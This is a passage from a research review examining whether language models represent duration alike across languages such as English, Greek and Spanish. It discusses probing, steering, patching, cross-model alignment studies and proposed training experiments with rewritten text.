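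But fragmentation cannot explain why most models do worse in Hausa than in English, because ordinary Hausa dates are less fragmented on average than English ones under every tokeniser in the study (0.33 against 0.44 in Gemma 3). At most, it explains why some models do worse in Hausa than other models do. The amount of text is a likelier reason for the gap between the languages, since the web corpus that the researchers used as a guide has 300 GB of English and 0.3 GB of Hausa. The study groups Arabic with Hausa as "low-resource", although Arabic has 28 GB, which is much closer to Chinese (47 GB) than to Hausa. Bhatia and colleagues call their conclusions about low-resource languages suggestive and their analysis of hidden states correlational.

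Some of the accuracy figures are also surprising in ways that have little to do with time. GPT-4o scored 71% in Arabic but 54% in English, and Qwen 3 averaged 42% with 4 billion parameters but 17% with 14 billion. Differences in how models phrase their answers, or errors by the model that marked them, could explain part of this. If a duration probe or task worked worse in Greek than in English, researchers would have to rule out all of these explanations before attributing the difference to metaphor.

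### Steering a model into another century

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, went beyond probing and changed the hidden states to move a model's answers into another historical period. They divided the history of Chinese and English into Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern periods. Four models then did 15 tasks in the character of each period, such as explaining how people measure time and distance. The average hidden state for a period, minus the average for the Modern one, gives a vector *v* for that period. The researchers added it to later hidden states in proportion to their length:

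*h*′ = *h* + λ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

with λ between 0.05 and 0.15. With an Old Chinese vector added, a Qwen model answered a question about how to live by quoting the *Book of Rites* on filial piety.

In the transfer test, the researchers applied English vectors to Chinese prompts and Chinese vectors to English prompts, then scored the people, inventions and other things the model named. Leakage is the share of these that came after the target period, and precision is the share from that period or earlier. The table gives the results for their most elaborate method, which mixes in real historical texts and fits a smooth curve through the periods.

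| Model | Precision, vectors from the same language | Precision, vectors from the other language | Leakage, vectors from the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

Transfer worked well in Llama, partly in the Qwen models and badly in Gemma, where leakage exceeded precision with all four methods. A simpler method that used a separate vector for each period instead of a curve failed in the base Qwen model, with a leakage of 0.70 and a precision of 0.15. An, Liu and colleagues conclude that Chinese and English share a continuous arrangement of historical time that separate vectors do not capture.

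The leakage and precision scores weaken that conclusion. By definition they should add up to 1, but in the base Qwen model they add up to 0.57. Presumably many answers named nothing that the researchers could date, so leakage may be low partly because the steered model named little at all.

The researchers also rotated the vectors before transferring them, using the rotation that brought one language's three historical vectors as close as possible to the other's. In the 5,120 dimensions of the Qwen models, a rotation can map any three vectors exactly onto any other three with the same lengths and angles between them. The rotated English vectors may therefore be near-copies of the Chinese ones, and would then work on Chinese prompts even if the two languages shared no direction for time. Fitting the rotation to unrelated words would be a fairer test. The paper also gives results without rotation,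 but it describes those vectors in one place as coming from the other language and in another as coming from the prompt's own language.

Finally, the vectors encode language as well as period. When the researchers added an Old English vector to a Chinese request for a poem about a snowstorm, the model wrote the poem in Old English. "Old" also refers to different dates in the two languages, since Old English ends in 1150 and Old Chinese in the third century AD. At best, the vector transferred a sense of how archaic a text is. A vector for long durations built from Greek sentences could likewise encode the Greek language as well as duration.

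### Grammar, difficulty and depth

The evidence of sharing is better for grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied properties such as tense, number and gender in 23 languages. They used Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for those 23 languages. For each language and property, they trained a classifier on hidden states from the middle layer and used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced the classifier.

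Up to half of these features were shared between languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of Llama's classifiers to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. In translations between English, French, German and Turkish, changing a single feature often turned, for example, a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, though this worked less well for some properties.

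Tense places an event before or after the present, so this result concerns order, not duration. It still shows that a model trained mostly on English can share an abstract property of time as widely as a model trained on many languages. However, the method may favour shared features, because the researchers trained the autoencoder mainly on English text, where a pattern peculiar to Greek would seldom appear. The autoencoder reconstructed other languages well overall, but it could still lack a separate feature for a Greek link between duration and amount, for example.

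Brinkmann and colleagues examined only one layer, but Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) compared all layers in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*. They translated about 4,000 competition maths problems into 20 languages and trained probes to predict how difficult people had found each problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes transferred best to other languages near layer 16 on average, but worked best in their training language near layer 30.

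Moving a probe from its best layer for transfer to its best layer within a language lowered its rank correlation on other languages by 0.177. Moving it the opposite way lowered the correlation within its own language by only 0.014. The middle layer therefore represents difficulty almost as well as the late one, and in a form that more languages share. Civelli and colleagues describe this as a common representation that later becomes specific to each language. The exact depth varies. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, both peaks are in the first half, near layers 9 and 14.

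The translated problems probably inflate transfer, because formulas and numerals look much the same in every version. The researchers also did not intervene on the hidden states, so the study does not show that the models use the shared representation.

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, found a similar pattern in probes that detect questions with false premises, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" In Qwen2.5-7B, these probes transferred worst in layer 3 and best in layer 19. Even in layer 19, the English probe's accuracy dropped from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer transferred better to other languages. Transfer can therefore depend on direction, so a study of duration should test both English to Greek and Greek to English.

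Xiao and colleagues also tried two ways of repairing transfer, which could help diagnose a failed duration probe. Mean-shifting adds the same vector to every hidden state in one language so that their average matches the other language's. Linear projection uses parallel sentences to fit a matrix that maps one language's hidden states onto the other's. Both improved transfer, and projection closed most of the gap.

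In the toy model, suppose the Greek durations lay at (5, 3), (5, 4) and (5, 5). The English probe, which takes the second number, would rank them correctly but make each one a thousand times too long, because the scale is logarithmic. Mean-shifting would fully correct this. If the Greek durations lay at (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0) instead, the probe would still predict the same duration for all three after mean-shifting, and only projection would help. So if mean-shifting repairs the probe, that would suggest the languages share a direction but have different starting points, whereas needing projection would suggest separate directions. Successful projection is not evidence of sharing by itself, because a large matrix can map almost any arrangement onto another.

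### Families of languages

Languages rarely share representations completely in a multilingual model. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that, in five models, fewer probes succeeded across languages than within a single language. How much languages share may also depend on how similar they are.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this with distributed alignment search, which patches a small subspace and checks for a predicted change in the answer. They looked for a single direction that controls, for example, whether a model continues "The man near the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and used it to change the verb in other languages. Across four models and 15 languages, directions found in one language worked in others much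 better than in controls where the words to be predicted were unrelated to the grammar, or where the directions came from a different grammatical construction.

The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax for all three constructions the team studied. Belonging to the same family, such as Romance, predicted the effect less consistently. The researchers also checked whether their directions merely linked words with their translations. They could run this check for two of the constructions, by replacing the words the model had to predict with new ones. The directions still worked, which counts against a purely word-by-word link.

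Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, found family structure in how models represent languages. They calculated directions such as the one from English words to their French translations, for four Germanic and four Romance languages. Directions for unrelated pairs were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions mostly involved related languages. The four languages of each family formed something like a tetrahedron, with one language at each corner. The paper did not study time, but family structure could confound a study of time metaphors. If English durations resembled Swedish ones more than Spanish ones, the reason might be that English and Swedish are both Germanic, rather than that both describe duration as length.

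The languages from the human experiments are useful here because their metaphors for duration don't follow language families. Greek and Spanish share the amount metaphor but belong to different branches of Indo-European and use different alphabets. English and Indonesian share the length metaphor but belong to different families. If metaphor shaped how a model represents duration, Spanish should resemble Greek more than English, whereas if family or script did, Spanish should resemble English more, because it shares an alphabet and many Latin-derived words with English.

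### Spatial tasks that change with the language

Spatial reasoning also varies with the prompt language, though it seems a likely candidate for a structure independent of language. For *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), An, Yang and colleagues wrote three kinds of spatial problems separately in English, Chinese and Arabic. In one kind, the model is told that A is left of B and B is above C, and has to infer where A is relative to C. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B solved 49% of these problems in English, 47.5% in Chinese and 31% in Arabic. With 200 problems per language, the Arabic gap is too large to be due to chance.

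The languages rank differently by probe score. R² for the relative positions was 0.37 in English, 0.24 in Chinese and 0.26 in Arabic, always near layer 19. Chinese was therefore close to Arabic in probe score but close to English in accuracy. On problems about following a series of movements, R² was highest in Chinese (0.46), but accuracy was highest in English. An, Yang and colleagues infer that a model can reach similar accuracy through different internal processes. But they trained and tested each probe within one language, so they did not test whether the languages share a direction. The problems were also not translations of each other, so wording could account for some of the differences.

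*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) avoided that problem by giving models the same mazes in English and Icelandic. At each step, the model received its coordinates and the distance to the wall in each direction, so only the words around the numbers changed. Claude Sonnet 4 solved at least one of five mazes up to size 12 × 12 in English but only up to 8 × 8 in Icelandic. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 11 × 11 to 8 × 8. Two other models reached the same size in both languages, and OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15 × 15 in both.

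Einarsson suggests that spatial reasoning in these models comes from patterns in language. The result for o3 makes this less convincing, because a fundamental dependence on English should affect a strong model too. A more modest explanation is that understanding Icelandic used up some of the weaker models' limited ability. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may well have closed in the best models of late 2026.

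### What else could make a duration probe transfer?

A probe may transfer between languages, or fail to, for reasons unrelated to whether the model represents time alike in both. For example, a probe trained on English could work on Greek at any layer because the two languages share digits, since Štefánik and colleagues found that a number probe trained on one layer could also read numbers in the other layers. A researcher could remove the shared tokens by spelling the numbers out or writing them in another script, such as Devanagari. But in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that models calculate much less accurately with numerals in rarely used scripts, although worked examples or a key to the symbols narrowed the gap.

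Translated text in the training data could also align the languages. *When Meanings Meet* examines EuroLLM, a European model, at 26 points in its training. The model's developers included pairs of sentences with the same meaning in different languages. For the first 90% of training, most of these pairs included an English sentence. In the last 10%, the developers added pairs that didn't include English, and translation of single words improved, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. The researchers suspect that the new pairs helped, though the developers also changed the rest of the training mix at that point.

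If a model learned its structure from translations, the structure would still be shared, but not for the reason the shared-structure account proposes. That account holds that models represent durations similarly across languages because an hour is as long in Athens as in London. Translations could produce the same similarity just because they often pair the Greek for "much time" with "a long time". Comparing models trained with and without parallel text would separate the two causes.

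The amount of training text also matters. In *When Meanings Meet*, how well a language fitted the shared space depended on its share of the training data, which ranged from about 1% for Estonian to half for English in the first phase. Spanish made up about 6%. Most models are trained on far more Spanish than Greek, so it would be unsurprising if English probes transferred better to Spanish, whichever account of duration is correct.

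### Does the model pass through English?

A probe could also transfer because the model converts every language into something like English in its middle layers. Much of the evidence for this English pivot comes from the logit lens. A model's final step multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state *h* from a middle layer:

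*p* = softmax(*Wh*)

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used this method on Llama-2 and found that English words became probable in the middle layers even when the model was translating between two other languages. *LinguaMap* (2026) lists this among several results that suggest an internal preference for English. But this preference seems to depend on training. About 89% of Llama-2's training text was English, whereas models trained mainly or additionally on Japanese default to Japanese, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025).

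Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, show that the answer also depends on the method. They first repeated the logit-lens test on translations between non-English languages. English words remained probable in Llama-2, but were less probable in the multilingual Aya-23 and even less probable in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

A further test compared three methods on the same hidden states, taken while models read exam questions in many languages. The raw logit lens gave a large share of the probability to English. The tuned lens, which first learns to convert each layer's hidden states into the format of the last layer, favoured the language of the question. So did a method that ignores words and checks which language's typical hidden states are closest to the model's current ones. The results differed most for moderately multilingual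 models such as Llama 3.1.

Each method has a known weakness. The logit lens relies on a middle layer already using the same format as the last one, and the tuned lens may replace the middle layer's language with the language the model is about to write. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different aspects of multilingual processing and that none directly reveals a single internal language. Brinkmann and colleagues take a similar view of grammar, suggesting that models work with concepts rather than English words, although these concepts are probably biased towards English distinctions.

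Such a lean matters for duration. Suppose a model reads the Greek phrase *megali nychta* ("big night"). If the logit lens decodes "long" in the middle layers, the model would have replaced the Greek metaphor with the English one. If it decodes "big", the word is English but the metaphor is still Greek. A test that only identifies the language of the decoded word would classify both as English.

### Comparing Greek and Spanish directly

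Transfer between Greek and Spanish can test for an English pivot without decoding words. If the model represents duration in both languages by copying English imperfectly, with unrelated errors, Greek and Spanish should resemble each other only through their resemblance to English. For example, if the cosine with the English duration direction is 0.9 for Greek and 0.8 for Spanish, the expected cosine between Greek and Spanish is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A higher value means that Greek and Spanish share something that English lacks.

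The researcher can measure this by removing the English direction from the other two and calculating the cosine between what remains:

*r* = (*c*_GS − *c*_GE *c*_SE) / √((1 − *c*_GE²)(1 − *c*_SE²))

Here *c*_GS is the cosine between Greek and Spanish, and *c*_GE and *c*_SE are their cosines with English. The table uses invented figures to show what each account predicts.

| Account | Greek–English | Spanish–English | Greek–Spanish | Remaining similarity *r* |
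|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pivot | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Neutral shared structure | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Phrasing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

If the languages share a neutral structure, English is one more imperfect copy of that structure, so removing it leaves some of what Greek and Spanish have in common, and the remaining similarity is positive. The phrasing account differs in predicting that Greek and Spanish resemble each other more than either resembles English.

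Greek and Spanish could also share something only because neither is English, for example because tokenisers split both into smaller pieces than English. Adding Swedish and Indonesian would test this, since both, like English, describe duration as length. If the phrasing account is right, Greek should have more in common with Spanish than with Swedish or Indonesian after the researcher removes the English direction. As with the lean, the researcher should also check how reliable each direction is and repeat the comparison for another property, such as weight.

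### Moving a duration from one language to another

Cosine similarity doesn't show whether the model uses what the languages share. A researcher could test this by patching a hidden state from a Greek sentence into a Spanish one. No published study appears to have done this with durations. The nearest example is the work on nouns in *When Meanings Meet*, which builds on a method by Dumas and colleagues.

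In the paper's illustration, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers take hidden states from prompts in which the model translates "mill" between other languages, average them, and insert the average at the last token of the Estonian word. If the model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the inserted state must have carried the concept without its original language. In the experiments, the target languages were English, Russian and Chinese. For most language pairs, translations produced this way were at least as accurate as ordinary ones, even early in training. Some of the apparent improvement came from changes in behaviour, such as choosing the intended sense of an ambiguous word.

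One version of the experiment excluded English from the prompts that supplied the hidden states. This does not rule out an English pivot, because a model translating from Spanish into Polish might still pass through English internally. The researchers also inserted hidden states from prompts in which the model only copied English words. A similar comparison would be useful for durations. If the model pivots through English, English hidden states should work at least as well in a Spanish sentence as Greek ones do.

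A duration also has parts that a noun lacks, so the design should reveal what has moved. Suppose a Spanish prompt states that a meeting lasted *veinte minutos* ("twenty minutes") and asks for the time in seconds. The researcher replaces the hidden state at the end of the expression with one from a Greek sentence about an hour and a half. The answer would show what the patch carried:

| Answer in seconds | What the patch carried |
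|---|---|
| 1,200 | Nothing that the model used |
| 90 | Only the number, giving 1.5 minutes |
| 72,000 | Only the unit, giving 20 hours |
| 5,400 | The whole duration |

The patch might also make the model answer in Greek. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) separates this change of language from the transfer of content, using a control that would suit this experiment. It compares the effect of patching in a hidden state from the matching sentence with that of one from a different sentence in the same language. If both change the output language but only the matching one brings the right content, then language and content transfer are distinct effects. In the duration test, a Greek hidden state for "three days" should produce 259,200, not 5,400. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses similar patches between separately trained models to change which capital city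 a model favours.

An answer of 5,400 would show that the model can use a Greek duration in a Spanish calculation. It would not show whether the model represents that duration more as a length or as an amount, because ninety minutes is 5,400 seconds under either metaphor. To test this, the researcher would have to combine the patch with an interference task. They would insert the Greek hidden state for a duration into an English prompt about a growing line, then measure whether the line's length distorts the estimate less than it does with an English hidden state.

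## Do models trained on different languages arrive at the same structure?

A multilingual model's training languages all shape the same weights, so switching its prompt from English to Greek changes the text it processes but not what it has learned. If the model learned from English text to associate duration with length, it might do so with Greek prompts too, and comparing the prompts would show no difference. Comparing a model trained only on English with one trained only on Greek avoids this problem. However, the two models' internal representations don't share a coordinate system, and their training texts differ in subject matter as well as wording.

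### Aligning separately trained models

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared three BERT models, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words. One learned from English, one from Chinese and one from French. Each has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. The researchers took 1,649 matching sentences from three versions of *The Little Prince* and averaged each model's hidden states within each sentence. For each layer, they then looked for the matrix *W* that brings one model's sentences *X* as close as possible to another's, *Y*:

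minimise ‖*XW* − *Y*‖², with *W*ᵀ*W* = *I*

Under the condition on *W*, it can rotate or reflect the points but not stretch them, so distances and angles within a language stay the same. In the earlier toy model, a 90-degree rotation would align the separate Greek direction for duration with the English one. If aligning two separate models takes such a rotation, that is not evidence that their structures differ, because each model's axes are arbitrary.

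Zada and colleagues fitted the rotation to half of the sentences and measured the correlation between the two models on the other half. Relative to untrained models, the correlation was 0.054 in the first layer, rose to 0.154 in the later middle layers and fell to 0.116 in the last. The English and French models were generally more similar to each other than to the Chinese model.

These correlations are low, perhaps partly because about 825 sentences is a small sample for fitting a rotation in 768 dimensions. But the choice of text probably made the languages look more alike. The researchers note that the book is written for young readers and that its translators tried to preserve the original meaning, both of which could reduce differences between languages.

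*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* used better-matched models from the Goldfish family. Its main analysis covered nine languages, each with a model of the same architecture trained on a comparable amount of text. With a rotation fitted to about 4,000 pairs of parallel sentences, the nearest sentence in the other model was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

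The same rotation also transferred facts between models. The researchers took the hidden state for a country from the English model, rotated it, and inserted it into a model trained on another language while that model was completing a sentence about a different country's capital. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Random hidden states raised it about half the time, and hidden states from the receiving model itself raised it in 76 to 98% of cases.

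Studies disagree about which layers are most alike across models. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) found the highest similarity in the first few layers of separately trained BERT models. In the Goldfish models, sentences matched their translations best in layers 6 to 8 of 12, but a different measure of similarity hardly changed with depth. Between the English Goldfish model and another English model of similar size, the middle layers were the least alike. A study of duration should therefore report results for every layer rather than assume any shared structure will be in the middle.

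### Could overall agreement hide a difference in duration?

Two models can agree almost perfectly overall and still represent duration differently. A common measure of agreement, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the models' patterns of similarity between sentences and equals 1 if the patterns match exactly. Suppose sentences vary in 100 independent, equally strong features, one of which is duration. If two models agreed perfectly on the other 99 and had nothing in common on duration, their CKA would still be 0.99.

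The actual scores allow for far greater differences. On one set of parallel sentences, the Goldfish models had an average CKA of 0.78 in the last layer. Shuffling the sentences so that they no longer matched reduced it to 0.17. After rotation, the remaining mismatch was 79 to 93% as large as the hidden states in the four language pairs examined. About nine-tenths of this mismatch lay outside the ten directions in which the receiving model varied most.

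The researchers argue that a mismatch in such minor directions may have little effect on the model's behavior. But duration may well be one of these directions, because few ordinary sentences differ mainly in how long something lasts. The mismatch could therefore include a real difference in how the models represent duration, or it could be noise.

To find out, researchers could fit the rotation to sentences that don't mention time, length or amount, then use it to map the English duration direction into the Greek model. If duration matched less well than weight or brightness, the languages would differ on duration in particular. They could also calculate the lean toward length, which needs no rotation, in the Goldfish models, which cover 350 languages. They would first have to check that models this small (at most 125 million parameters) put durations in the right order.

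### One world or similar texts?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence includes the finding that, as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. If the hypothesis holds for duration, better models should represent it more similarly, whatever language they were trained on.

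Part of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that measures such as CKA rise with the number of dimensions, even when the representations are unrelated. Taking the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score further. The effect of dimensions would be severe in a small study of duration. If two models gave random hidden states of 768 numbers to 28 durations, their CKA would be about 0.96. Real hidden states vary in fewer directions, which lowers this figure, but researchers would still need to compare every score with scores from shuffled durations.

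When Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared, but the models still matched in which items were each other's nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the growth can disappear because of how the correction handles the best-matching layers, so overall convergence remains an open question.

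Agreement about nearest neighbours would not show whether the models share a metaphor for duration. The nearest neighbours of "90 minutes" are probably other durations, such as "two hours". English and Greek models could agree on all of them and still differ in how strongly they associate duration with length.

Models may also converge for reasons other than learning about the same world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and the statistics of the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data.

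In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four levels of rules to generate sentences in artificial languages that didn't describe any world. Two languages shared the upper levels but had different rules and symbols in the lower ones, much as translations share content but not words. Small models trained separately on each language still arrived at similar internal arrangements, with the closest match in the middle layers. The match was closer when the languages shared more levels.

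Defenders of the convergence hypothesis can answer that real languages share structure because their speakers live in the same world. Colour can help separate the two explanations, because researchers can compare a model's arrangement of colours with human perception. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the arrangement was partly the same across languages but matched perception only weakly. A model's colour arrangements in different languages can therefore resemble one another more than they resemble human perception.

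Translated text could produce some of that agreement. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) compared bilingual models trained on the same facts in the same languages, but with different amounts of parallel text. The models that generalised poorly went through a phase in which they grouped sentences by language rather than by meaning. Translation could also affect separately trained models if one is trained on translations of the other's texts. In an audit of the nine main Goldfish corpora, at most 0.1% of lines were in English, but such an audit cannot detect French text translated from English.

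Under the theory of Doshi and colleagues, whether duration metaphors affect a model's middle layers depends on the level at which the languages differ. If "long" and "much" are only two ways of wording the same content, they belong to the lower levels, and English and Greek models should agree about duration in their middle layers. If the metaphors also affect which concepts a model groups together, the languages differ at a higher level, and the middle layers should differ too. The researchers found that subtracting from each layer what can be predicted from the previous one makes translations look more alike, both in their artificial languages and in models such as Mistral-7B. If a tendency to represent duration as length remained after that subtraction, it would be less likely to come from wording carried forward from earlier layers.

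### Crossing a model's origin with the language of the prompt

Models can converge and still show some effects of language. Testing models of different origins in each language can separate the effects of training from those of the prompt. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested American and Chinese models with English and Chinese prompts. They chose eight tasks, none about duration, on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ, and ran each combination of model and language 100 times per task.

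In one task, GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 rated possible causes of a colleague's lateness. Chinese prompts led to slightly more emphasis on collective causes and slightly less on individual ones, as in people. But for individual causes, only ERNIE's ratings changed significantly with the prompt language. In another task, the models reversed the human pattern. East Asians more often pair a seagull with the sky than with a dog, yet GPT-4o made more such pairings than ERNIE, and ERNIE made fewer in Chinese than in English.

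The design is useful, but it compares models by country of origin rather than by training language. The two models in each task both learned from English and Chinese, and they also differ in architecture, company and later training. In one condition, ERNIE gave calm, positive feelings the highest possible rating on all 100 runs, which Hu and colleagues attribute to training it to be a cheerful assistant. Each task compared only one American model with one Chinese model, and repeating it 100 times shows only how consistently each model answers.

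A study of duration could separate the effects of training language and prompt language more cleanly by using bilingual models that differ only in their training mix, some with 90% English and 10% Greek and others with the reverse. Models trained on only one language would not work because they could not understand prompts in the other. If training language matters, the mostly English models should lean further toward length than the mostly Greek ones, whether the prompts are in English or Greek. If only the prompt matters, both sets of models should change equally when the prompt language changes.

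*Under the Shadow of Babel* gives clearer evidence that prompt language has an effect. The researchers wrote 400 chains of cause and effect in matching English and Chinese, such as a toaster heating, the bread toasting and an aroma spreading. Some versions put the cause first. Others put the final effect first, which is common in English but rare in Chinese. The main model, a small Qwen, relied so heavily on the usual Chinese order that reversing it lowered accuracy more in Chinese than in English. The model scored about 91% on the dataset in both languages, so a general weakness in Chinese doesn't explain the difference.

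The researchers also measured how much attention later tokens paid to each part of the chain, averaging over tokens so that longer words didn't score higher just for their length. Subjects and words such as "if" received more attention in Chinese, while verbs and words such as "therefore" received more in English. But when the model answered correctly, its hidden states were very similar in both languages. Similarly, the metaphor a language uses for duration might affect how a model processes a phrase but not the representation it reaches. The study used multilingual models, so it cannot show what either language contributed during training.

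Some other differences between speakers do not appear in models. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, asked 320 people which object somebody meant by "this" or "that". English speakers reliably distinguished near from far, but about a third kept their own viewpoint when the other person was speaking. Chinese speakers switched viewpoints easily but split about evenly over which object "that" referred to. Five leading models from 2025, two of them Chinese, showed no such difference between the languages and defaulted to English-like reasoning. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019), an earlier test using word vectors, found evidence against the idea that a noun's grammatical gender shapes how speakers view the object. Whether metaphors affect how models represent duration therefore has to be tested separately.

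### Rewriting the training text

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to a native language, so the decisive experiment is impossible with people. Casasanto and colleagues could only randomly assign students to 20 minutes of practice with a metaphor. With models, a researcher can rewrite one body of text so that only the metaphor for duration differs, then train an identical small model on each version. No published study appears to have done this.

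Related studies show that the method is practical. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on children's stories in which invented words replaced real ones. Invented words would suit duration too, because swapping real words, such as "a much meeting" for "a long meeting", would make only one version of the text ungrammatical. The table uses "dax" for "long" and "fep" for "big". Their opposites, "short" and "small", would also need invented words.

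| Version of the text | A long rope | A big pile | A long meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length metaphor | dax rope | fep pile | dax meeting |
| Amount metaphor | dax rope | fep pile | fep meeting |
| No spatial metaphor | dax rope | fep pile | gop meeting |

Every version describes the same events, with the same durations and translated content, so neither the events nor the source texts could explain a difference between the models. The researcher would first check that each model had learned its metaphor, for example by testing whether it preferred "dax meeting" to "fep meeting". All later tests would leave out the invented words, so that a shared word alone could not produce the result.

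The first test compares geometry, meaning how durations are spaced and how far they lean toward length. The phrasing account predicts a greater lean in the length version than in the amount version, while the shared-structure account predicts no difference. The spacing may well be the same in every version, because words such as "bus" and "mortgage" still occur near the same units of time.

A lean might not affect the model's answers, so the second test looks for a causal subspace. The researcher finds directions that carry duration in each model, then replaces the information in them with that from a sentence about a distance or a volume. In the length version, inserting a greater distance should raise the model's estimate of duration more than inserting a greater volume does, and the reverse should hold in the amount version.

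The third test measures how much an irrelevant length or volume interferes with the model's estimate of duration. The model reads that a train is 200 or 400 metres long, then predicts how many minutes it stood at a station. In a matching set, a tank holds 200 or 400 litres and the model predicts how many minutes an alarm rang. The larger number might raise the estimate by itself, but it would do so in both sets. The test therefore checks whether length interferes more than volume in one version and less in the other.

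### What would the experiment have to control for?

Training is partly random, so each version needs several models. The researcher can pair models across versions by giving both the same starting weights and the same order of sentences. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* used three models per condition. With three pairs, all three would differ in the predicted direction by chance one time in eight. With ten pairs, all ten would do so about one time in a thousand.

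A second problem is mistakes in the rewritten texts. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) reports that the software used to analyse sentences made errors that put many mistakes into the altered texts, which may explain some of the results. Such errors would affect the versions in the duration experiment unequally. If the software misclassified "a long road" as a duration, the amount version would wrongly contain "fep road", while the length version would correctly contain "dax road". The researcher should check a sample by hand and add a similar number of wrong words to the length version.

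Rewriting can also change the amount of each kind of text. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) removed 148,367 sentences with complex noun phrases and added 664,272 simpler variants of them. Replacing one word at a time would avoid this, though "dax" would still be more common in the length version than in the amount version.

A swap in an unrelated domain would help with that. In two more versions, duration keeps its own word, "gop", while hot objects are "dax" in one and "fep" in the other. If temperature words are about as common as duration words, this changes the frequency of "dax" by a similar amount without changing how the text describes duration, so the lean of duration should stay the same. If the lean of temperature changes as much as that of duration did in the main experiment, sharing a word links any two concepts, and duration is not a special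 case.

Replacing "long" and "short" may not be enough to remove the length metaphor. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) concerns phrases such as "a beautiful five days". Models trained without any such phrases still reached 47% accuracy on them, about 41 points above chance, apparently by generalising from related phrases. A model could similarly learn to link duration with length from "extend", "lengthy" or "stretch", so the rewriting has to cover those words too.

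Small changes to a text might also have little effect, as Karkada and colleagues found when they removed the sentences that paired months. Longer journeys take more time in every version of the text, so the metaphor might shift the lean without reversing it. Training more models on texts with 25, 50 and 75% of each metaphor would show how large the shift is. It would also better reflect the difference between English and Greek, which differ in how often they use each metaphor.
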